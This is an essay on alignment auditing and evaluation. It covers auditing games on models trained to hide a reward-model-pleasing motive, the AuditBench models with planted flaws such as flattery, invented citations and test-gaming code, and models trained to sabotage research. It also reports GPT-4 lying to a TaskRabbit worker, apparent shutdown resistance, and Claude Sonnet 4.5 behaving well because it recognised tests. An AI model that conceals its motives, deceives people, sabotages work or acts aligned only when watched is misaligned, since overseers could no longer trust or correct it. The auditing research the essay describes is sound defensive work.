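In 2025 Anthropic ran the game on a version of its language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. The motive concerned reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters by scoring a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the red team trained the model to have this motive.

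First, the model was trained on many invented documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases with its users and to conceal this. It added chocolate to recipes, for example, because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher.

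This flaw is subtler than the rifle. Anybody who chats with the model for an hour will notice that the recipes are odd, but the auditor has to find the single motive behind dozens of seemingly unrelated oddities, and the model doesn't admit to it. Anthropic later rebuilt the flaw in an open model. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reported that the new model acted on the motive in situations its training hadn't covered and hid it from automated attempts to extract it.

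Four teams investigated the original without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. The auditors' tools included sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained documents that explained the whole motive in plain English.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that Anthropic built to replay the game. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. A single run won 13% of the time, and the agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability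 tools were key to winning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in a further experiment, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as an indirect way to search for the invented documents. If so, the internals added little to what an auditor could learn by searching the training data for "reward model".

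A developer has its own training data, so searching that data is a legitimate way to audit, but it isn't evidence that anyone can detect a motive by examining a network's internals. The search would also fail if a bad motive didn't come from any particular document, which seems more likely outside an experiment.

### The same game without the training data

In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers tried again with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained to describe an activation in words and to rebuild the activation from that description. They trained it only on generic text and gave the auditing agent no training data to search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the motive 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools.

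In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and, in the process, read descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions described the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases, and in a separate check a few mentioned the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind adding it.

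This is the first good evidence that a tool can get a hidden motive out of a language model's internals without help from the documents that put it there, and it is a real advance on 2025. There are several reasons not to make too much of it:

- The autoencoder started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. An auditor of a real model could do the same, but the tool is then partly a way of getting a copy to talk.
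- The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias there. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.
- The tool helped agents explain the oddities they had noticed, but didn't significantly increase the number they noticed.

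Plain search also remained very effective. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, found them almost immediately, and the new tool gave these agents no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

(The 13% from 2025 and the 12–15% from 2026 look alike but aren't comparable. The agent, its set-up and the grading all changed, and the earlier agent had the training data.)

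### Fifty-six models

All of these results concern one flaw in one model. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that the field should have a suite of standard tests, and that auditing researchers' job is to build tools that raise an agent's score on them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues supplied such a suite in *AuditBench* (February 2026).

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, another is inventing citations about AI safety, and another is flattering everyone. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed them examples of good denials or a stricter one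 that also penalised confessions. Each behaviour was planted with all four combinations of these methods, which produced 56 models.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could also chat with the model as an ordinary user would, and it could make ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
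|---|---|
| A helper that gives the model many raw texts to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forces many different openings on its answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| The model's activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The top three tools do not use the model's internals. They succeeded mostly on models that had learned their flaw from documents, where prompting the model to continue raw text worked over 80% of the time. A model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to write more of them, so this method is another way to get at the training data.

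Tools that use the internals did worse. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and with the milder training against confession, the five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three or four points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they did help in individual cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when somebody mentions a specific law, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in 1 run of 16. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation helped it succeed in 8 runs, compared with 15 when it used the forced openings.

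Part of the problem is how the agents use the tools. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. That seems likely, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026. The suite also predates natural language autoencoders, though it did include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about an activation. These were one of the two strongest internal tools.

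Prompting isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate game from 2025 in which access to models' outputs alone wasn't sufficient for auditors to spot the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### How much a clean audit should reassure anyone

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has a serious flaw, and an audit catches a fraction $c$ of such flaws. Assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

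$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{clean audit}) = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, an audit that catches 12% of the flawed models finds 12 and passes the other 988, of which 88 are flawed. A model that passes therefore has an 8.9% chance of being flawed, down from 10%, which hardly justifies the audit. If the audit catches 90%, 910 models pass and ten of them are flawed, so the chance falls to 1.1%.

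| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Natural language autoencoder, no training data | 8.9% |
| 22% | Average tool on the hardest AuditBench models | 8.0% |
| 58% | Best tool across AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 1.1% |
| 99.1% | Hypothetical | 0.1% |

The last row shows that even a modest form of certification would be demanding. To lower the probability of a flaw from one in ten to one in a thousand, an audit must miss fewer than one flaw in a hundred.

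Running the 12% audit many times would help less than it would if runs failed independently. With an independent 12% chance of finding the flaw each time, 20 clean runs would bring the risk below 1%. But some flaws are hard for a given tool to find, and repeating the audit mostly finds the easy ones again. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Using different kinds of tools should help more than using one tool repeatedly.

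The assumption about false alarms is also generous. Every model the agents saw in the hidden-motive game was flawed, so nobody measured how often they would report a flaw in a sound one. An agent that gets ten guesses will nearly always report some flaw. If an audit flagged sound models as often as flawed ones, a clean result would leave the chance of a flaw unchanged at 10%, whatever the catch rate.

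Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include models without a planted flaw. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. The auditor was a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. He had two hours to review about 2,100 conversations between an automated tester and the models, without access to the models' internals, and he classified all five correctly.

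The automated tester's summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had recorded clear cases of sabotage by the other two, but these cases were lost among thousands of transcripts in which all five models misbehaved in vaguer ways. The auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

Catching all three saboteurs is a good result, but three is a small sample. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row one time in twenty. With a 37% detection rate, a clean audit would lower the probability that a model is a saboteur from, say, 10% to 6.5%. Treutlein and colleagues also call their saboteurs overt, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing or to notice a test.

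### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A catch rate from a game is useful for Bayes' rule only if real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, and there are reasons to think planted ones are easier. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that training a language model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of what the model represents, whereas a flaw that develops gradually over the whole of training may be much more spread out.

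AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours in models using different training methods. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. The catch rate therefore depends on how the flaw was planted as well as on the tool, and nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, is closest to how a real flaw would arise.

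Planted flaws may be harder to find than the average natural flaw, but still easier than the worst ones, which are what safety audits are meant to find. The builders of these models tried to stop them from confessing, and a natural flaw might come with no such concealment. Natural flaws can also leave evidence in the training data, like the wrongly translated examples that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian.

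One remedy is to let flaws arise during training instead of planting them by hand. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends test models whose flaws could plausibly have arisen in real training, on the grounds that such flaws should look roughly the same inside the model as real ones. Its own candidates are models that learn to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning and then start to misbehave more broadly. This seems like the right direction, although the builder has less control over what the flaw turns out to be and so is less certain what auditors should find.

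Researchers may also build tools that suit a fixed set of tests. Anthropic used the hidden-motive game both to develop its 2025 agent and to score it, and acknowledged that the score might not carry over to other models. This matters because developers have begun to cite these games as evidence that their audits work. In a critique of the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research objected that the report's auditing games were "not clearly representative".

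The games also leave out the case that Olah set aside in 2019, in which a model actively tries to deceive the interpretability tools. The models in AuditBench learned to resist questions and attempts to force the opening words of their answers, and the model with the hidden motive learned to keep it out of its answers. None of them were trained to resist someone reading their activations.

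## Why tests of behaviour took the lead

The auditor who picked out Anthropic's three saboteurs did so by reading conversations, without looking inside any model. Most of the evidence that companies publish about the safety of their language models also comes from behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by what it does on chosen tasks and prompts. Machine learning researchers have always scored classifiers on test data. In 2023, evaluators began testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into a network or copy itself onto another computer, and companies began tying release decisions to the results.

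### From a feared harm to a score

Evaluators start by naming a harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine capabilities of a model that could contribute to such harm: cyberattack, deception, manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself.

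Nobody can safely test most of these harms directly, so evaluators break each one into steps and build a harmless task for each step. To steal a password by email, for instance, a model has to choose a target, gather facts about them, write a convincing message and build a fake login page. If every step is necessary, a model that can't do one can't carry out the plan alone, though it might still succeed if a person or another program does that step.

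The evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They vary the prompts, give the model tools and, if they can, train it further on the task. Let $E$ be all the ways of setting up model $M$. The quantity that matters is

$$C(M) = \max_{e\in E}\ \text{score}(M,e)$$

Evaluators can try only some of the set-ups in $E$, so the best score they see is a lower bound on $C(M)$. A high score proves that the model has the ability, but a low score may just mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better.

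Fifty failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. At that rate, an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success would need about 17 attempts on average.

Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold, which they ideally set in advance and some way below the dangerous level. The comparison also needs a baseline. When experts tested whether GPT-4 could help people research weapons, they put the same questions to the model and to search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours. Someone still has to decide how much help of this kind is too much.

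### "Cannot" and "would not"

A low score supports the argument that a model can't cause the harm, whatever it or its users intend. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument. They distinguish it from a control argument, in which monitoring and other restrictions stop a capable model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, in which the model could do harm but reliably wouldn't. If models become much more powerful, a fourth argument might rest on deferring to AI advisers that people have reason to trust. They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as models improved.

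The certificate that Olah described is the strictest form of a trustworthiness argument. An inability argument must also hold for every way a user might realistically set the model up. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger explained why an inability argument is still easier to support. If a model hides its skill at hacking, evaluators can train it on hacking tasks, where holding back earns a bad score, so every training step pushes it towards showing what it can do. But if a model with bad intentions pretends to be well behaved, it already gets a perfect score on tests of good behaviour, so training has nothing to correct.

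Hubinger therefore accepted behavioural tests for capabilities but doubted that they could ever settle whether a model is aligned. An extreme case shows the difficulty. A model might misbehave only when someone shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and no tester could produce that input. (A real model could use a simpler cue, such as any sign that it is no longer being tested.)

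Hubinger proposed that evaluations also test how well developers understand their models, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He didn't insist on mechanistic interpretability, but neither he nor anyone else knew how a developer could prove its understanding. Predicting a model's behaviour wouldn't prove it, because a developer could do that by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Auditing games test a developer's tools more than its understanding of a particular model. Hubinger also considered causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by disturbing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant, but it would accept the useless explanation that every part of the model matters for everything. So in 2023, regulators had no alternative to behavioural tests that was ready to adopt.

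### What ARC tested on GPT-4

The best-known early test came from ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which later became a separate organisation called METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes how ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It wanted to know whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

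In one exchange, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker for help with a test meant to keep robots out, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have impaired vision. The exchange shows that the model could deceive someone, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task. The inability argument that Clymer and colleagues later set out shows how much was still missing:

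| What the argument needs | ARC's test of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| A list of the ways the model could cause harm | ARC studied one; other experts covered other harms |
| Tasks that the model would have to master first | Phishing, setting up a server, hiring people and others |
| Failure even after training on those tasks | ARC couldn't train the model |
| Confidence that this training draws out hidden ability | ARC couldn't train the model |
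| Continued failure as the model changes | The released version could read longer texts and solve problems better |
| Testers about as inventive as users | Unknown, with far more users than testers |

OpenAI concluded only that the model was probably not yet able to replicate on its own, and added that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version with ARC's own training. On 17 March, ARC published a post by Barnes saying that the group didn't consider current systems capable enough to pose very large risks but thought this could change quickly. In December, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described the method more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude, which could complete only the easiest of their tasks.

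At the time, ARC Evals was also considering whether to certify companies that committed to checking their systems' safety. Such a certificate would have covered a company's procedures and been much easier to achieve than a proof about its networks.

### From a test to a duty

Two months after GPT-4's release, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities proposed evaluating models at every stage of development. Developers would test smaller models before a big training run, then keep testing during the run, before release and after release. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, capability tests come first, and only models found to have such abilities need strong evidence of good behaviour.

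That September, Anthropic made such tests part of company policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and required stronger security and safeguards once a model's test results reached the next level. The announcement also suggested that the company might have to use interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically at a higher level, whose requirements Anthropic hadn't yet written.

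In November the British government founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. According to METR, many developers have adopted policies built on the same idea. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Providers who sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, define unacceptable levels of risk in advance, test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and try to ensure the tests draw out a model's full ability.

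The thresholds are still a weak point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which says the company keeps a threat model for each kind of harm it tracks and sets corresponding capability thresholds. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The reviewers gave OpenAI only 20% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the thresholds weren't explicitly linked to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

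*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that many companies compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. If each release raises an attack's success rate by five percentage points, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases add 50 points. The paper also notes that risk thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is assumed to be a novice or an expert, which can completely change the result.

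### What caused the change

The most obvious reason tests of behaviour took the lead is that language models are easy to test. A tester can ask one to write a phishing email and then read what it produces. An image classifier from 2017 could only choose among 1,000 labels, so there was little dangerous behaviour to test for.

In 2025, Nanda described to Wiblin a case that his team at Google DeepMind had investigated without using any interpretability tools. In some experiments, a model appeared to resist being shut down. To find out why, the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model had ten maths problems to do, and its reasoning was that it couldn't finish them if it was switched off. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero, and they ended the project.

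Ease of prompting made behavioural tests possible, but it doesn't explain when they took the lead. GPT-3 was just as easy to prompt in 2020 as later models were, and OpenAI released it without anything like ARC's tests. The timing fits better with a change in what people feared. By 2023 models could write useful code and operate other software, and the urgent question was what they could do. A list of features is a poor way to answer that, because a model that can only explain a software vulnerability and one that can exploit it might both have a feature for it. The quickest way to tell them apart is to have them try to exploit it.

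This explanation fits capability tests well but other tests less well. Half of the programme that Shevlane and colleagues proposed concerned alignment, and they explicitly wanted evaluations to cover mechanisms as well as behaviour, citing *Zoom In*. One reason they gave was that a model aware of its situation could deliberately behave well during a test.

Inability arguments allowed developers to put that problem off, because they don't need to prove that a model has good intentions if it can't do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to rest mostly on other arguments. Developers have been putting the problem off for quite a while. In its critique of the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research suggested that the model's inability to carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected might be the most important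 argument in such reports.

Another possible cause is that neurons in language models were hard to label. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare, which can't have made interpretability look ready for use. However, the most discouraging scores came out in 2023, after ARC had tested GPT-4, and most researchers responded by building dictionaries of features, not by taking up behavioural tests. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the difficulty came partly from the methods of the time, but researchers could still have changed direction because they believed the neurons themselves were the problem.

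Limited access explains why outsiders tested behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues expected outside researchers to work mostly through an API, which usually lets them send prompts and receive answers but not see activations. ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4 but couldn't train any of them. Yet OpenAI, which had all the weights, also relied on experts who questioned the model and on automatic scoring of its answers, so giving outsiders more access wouldn't have produced a different kind of safety report in 2023.

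Lack of time seems a more important reason. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside testers the same month, and did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. Researchers had needed months to study GoogLeNet's ten curve detectors alone. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs evidence that other people will accept. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that behaviour is the most likely source of such evidence. A transcript in which a model sabotages research needs relatively little explanation, whereas a reading from a feature dictionary convinces only people who trust the dictionary and its labels. Redwood accepts that a model's internals could help people interpret the transcript, for example by showing that the sabotage was deliberate.

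However, most of the institutions that now need quick results came too late to have started the change. Anthropic's policy and the British institute both followed ARC's test. Their demands probably made the change last, because once a policy ties a decision to a score, someone has to produce that score for every new model.

The break-up of the original circuits group is the weakest explanation. After Olah moved to Anthropic, his team worked on language models, and Distill stopped publishing in July 2021. Its volunteer editors cited burnout. This helps explain why nobody finished mapping GoogLeNet. But Olah's group at Anthropic was still active before tests of behaviour took the lead, and published its work on induction heads and superposition in 2022.

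### The critics of 2023

While evaluators were testing GPT-4, two critics asked what interpretability had achieved for safety. The first, Stephen Casper, who led the experiments with planted triggers in image classifiers, began a series of essays called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* in February 2023. He objected that researchers often chose examples that made their methods look good, worked on toy problems, needed a lot of expert labour and rarely produced anything an engineer could use. In his view, a good explanation should let people predict new behaviour, edit the model to change its behaviour, or replace the model with a simpler program.

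Casper gave a reason to distrust circuits in particular. Earlier work had shown that deleting unhelpful weights can be enough to make a network perform a task, so finding a part that performs a task in isolation doesn't show that the whole network uses it that way. Wang and colleagues' tests of the two-names circuit in GPT-2 small, which Casper praised, partly address this problem because they involved removing heads from the running model.

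He was also unimpressed by the pictures of a neuron that supposedly responds to cats, foxes and cars, and joked that the car bonnets looked more like pool tables. According to the 2026 accounts of Cammarata's essay, GoogLeNet's cat-and-car neuron does respond to the corner of a pool table, so his joke was closer to the neuron's behaviour than the label most of the field was using.

Casper doubted that interpretability would get far in certifying what a model would always or never do, because tiny changes to an input can make a network behave in completely unexpected ways. He still wanted exploratory research to continue, but as a smaller share of the work. One reader replied that Casper's demand for fully automatic explanations was too strict, since it would be enough for the human labour to grow much more slowly than the network. Casper also set two challenges in which researchers had to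 recover the rule that a small network had learned. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both that May, which answered the charge that researchers only explain tasks they have picked themselves, although the solutions still dealt only with toy networks.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a broader attack, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He thought the enumeration argument was doomed. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a system that recognises guns or to one that uses them, so an examiner can't call the feature itself safe or dangerous. Dangerous properties such as situational awareness are also made of ordinary parts. A model that knows the date, its location and what its users need already has several of these parts, and removing them would make it less useful.

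Segerie also argued that researchers had already built tools that automatically label the neurons of vision networks, and that this hadn't changed how people make such networks safe. The point is fair about usefulness but less fair about the enumeration argument, because tools such as Network Dissection left many neurons unlabelled.

He also predicted that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would probably have done so by ordinary prompting. The evidence since then mostly supports him. The most successful tools in AuditBench work through prompts, and Nanda's team read text to explain the apparent resistance to shutdown. The main exception so far is the natural language autoencoder, which in 2026 helped agents find a hidden motive that they almost never found without it.

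Segerie preferred to monitor what models write while they reason. He thought there was about a 60% chance that models would have to spell out any dangerous plan in readable English. Hubinger, replying to the essay, doubted that a model would need to write down its deception in any legible form. Nanda later described to Wiblin a study in which models sometimes gave inconsistent answers when researchers reversed a comparison, such as whether magnesium or aluminium has the higher atomic number. The models supported each answer with plausible reasons and never mentioned the order of the question. This shows that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, although it isn't an example of scheming.

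Hubinger's more important reply was that Segerie had quoted his view that detecting deception with interpretability is hard, but not his view that the alternatives are even harder. He thought that if evaluations became the main tool for governing AI, good ones would probably need interpretability. This is a strong reply to anyone who would rely on behaviour alone, but it doesn't rescue the enumeration argument, because interpretability could be necessary and still not work.

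Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, rejected Segerie's way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie answered that this defence would protect any research programme from criticism. Segerie seems right about how to divide up a limited number of researchers, and Ngo conceded that newcomers were probably choosing interpretability too often. But Ngo's argument is a reason not to abandon the field just because it hadn't yet been useful.

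*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* later agreed that Segerie had three valid reasons for doubt, but objected that claiming interpretability fails to improve safety in nearly all plausible futures means ruling out a great many ways it might help. In a later review of his own essay, Segerie accepted that some of its claims were no longer correct and considered progress more feasible than before, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders then did badly in the 2025 comparisons with simple probes, so his original doubts about them look better founded than his revision.

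*The limited upside of interpretability* goes further than either critic, arguing that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. This is a good case for realistic tests, but it helps less with the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to seize power, because nobody can safely run the model in them.

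### Whether interpretability retreated

Evaluators took on a job that interpretability researchers had only hoped to do, since no company had ever based a release decision on a list of features. The dates don't fit the idea that researchers settled for testing after trying and failing to certify networks from the inside. When Elhage and colleagues published the enumeration argument in September 2022, OpenAI had already begun recruiting testers for GPT-4, and ARC's results appeared six months later.

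Wiblin writes that the field still grew, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025. In 2023, Segerie complained that it attracted too many people. In one training course for AI safety researchers that June, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. A participant replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, and that interpretability suited the purpose. Hackathons on interpretability drew about three times as many people as those on other topics.

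Segerie reported in 2023 that Redwood Research and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, had partly moved from interpretability to other work, while Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had active new teams. Despite the field's growth, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, still describes mounting concern that much of the research has had no practical effect, and proposes judging it by the decisions it lets people make outside the field.

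## What is asked of interpretability now

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team commits to problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and have measurable results. It can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time and money, but it now treats that programme as one bet among several and thinks a typical new researcher will do more good working on something else.

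### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Several of its reasons are obstacles that had been accumulating for years. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, self-repair makes experiments that remove a component harder to interpret, and nobody expects weight-sparse models to become efficient enough for leading systems. The systems to be explained had also changed. A model that writes thousands of tokens, calls tools and reads back the results runs a far longer algorithm than a single pass through the network, and most existing methods handle it poorly.

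The team also thought it had been fooling itself about its progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but when the error only fell from, say, 30% to 25%, nobody knew what an auditor could do that they couldn't do before. The team learned more from practical tasks, where dictionaries mostly did worse than simpler methods.

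Projects now start with a North Star, which is Google DeepMind's term for a stepping stone towards safe AI, and a proxy task that gives feedback today. For example, if the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task is to try to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. Researchers begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and invent new ones only when those fail. They may still follow their curiosity, but the Google DeepMind team aims to stop exploring after two weeks and look for a task that would check what they found.

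This approach suits people who want results within about ten years, and the team takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI will arrive in two to five. Someone confident that it will take much longer has less reason to follow the approach. A more encouraging reason for the change is that researchers can now study some of the behaviour they worry about in systems that people use. Recent models cheat on tasks and recognise tests, whereas GoogLeNet had no hidden agenda to find.

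Nanda doesn't expect any method to guarantee safety, whether it examines behaviour or internals, but he still considers partial understanding useful. On this view, interpretability would be used to detect safety problems rather than to certify that a network is safe.

Earlier in 2025, Amodei had set out Anthropic's goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". In the same essay, he strongly expected an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose even very advanced systems within five to ten years. He expected such checks to become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models. But he advised governments not to mandate them yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. 2027 is now weeks away, and the 12–15% success rate in the 2026 auditing game is far short of Anthropic's goal.

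### What a task can't reward

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious programme. He argued mainly that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it will stop working, and that future models may differ a great deal from the ones they tested it on.

Other critics worry that judging research by task metrics discourages work aimed at understanding. A team that has to beat a baseline within months will choose methods that can do so quickly, and early on those will nearly always be prompts and probes. The study of curve detectors would have failed such a test because it didn't solve a problem for anyone outside the field.

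DeepMind's team answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to uncover a goal that someone else has planted in a model, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop some behaviour. The team also acknowledges that its approach could go wrong. A lie detector that detects only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do well on a benchmark but miss any strategic deception.

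This is a good account of what should count as success, but it is weaker on timing, since some kinds of understanding may take years to yield predictions. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how long to fund work that hasn't yet passed a test, and even on that the two sides are closer than the word "pivot" suggests. Gao's team used a circuit from a sparse model to predict a mistake that ordinary models then made, which is the kind of result DeepMind asks for. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, the ambitious programme may also take less work than DeepMind assumed in 2025.

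### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed too well

Behavioural tests have meanwhile created a need for work on models' internals, because researchers can't tell from a perfect score whether a model is well behaved or just good at recognising tests. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

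Developers respond by making the tests more realistic, but OpenAI observes in *How we measure alignment* that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead changed the model's activations during the test, using a steering vector. The recipe needs only two prompts. One tells the model that it is undergoing a test, and the other is a matched control without that information. The researchers record the activations at layer $l$ for both and subtract:

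$$v_l = h_l(\text{test prompt}) - h_l(\text{control prompt})$$

Most of what the prompts have in common cancels out. What remains should be roughly the direction in which the model represents "this is a test". While the model then works through an alignment test, the researchers subtract a multiple of this vector from its activations:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l - \alpha\,v_l$$

The strength $\alpha$ must be large enough to weaken the recognition but small enough to leave the model coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in the later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the team steered at every layer and kept the added vector to about a tenth of the typical length of an activation.

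Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time with the vector subtracted. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on them and hopes that they would supply cleaner directions.

Subtracting the vector may have side effects, because a prompt about testing may change more than one thing in the model, and the vector then includes all those changes. Suppose the activations hold only two numbers, one for "this is a test" and one for "be careful", and the model misbehaves when the second falls below 0.4. During a test the numbers are 1 and 0.8. If the test prompt also made the model more careful than the control did, the vector might be (1, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves 0 and 0.3, and the model misbehaves. The researchers see the model stop recognising the test and start misbehaving, but the loss of caution caused the misbehaviour.

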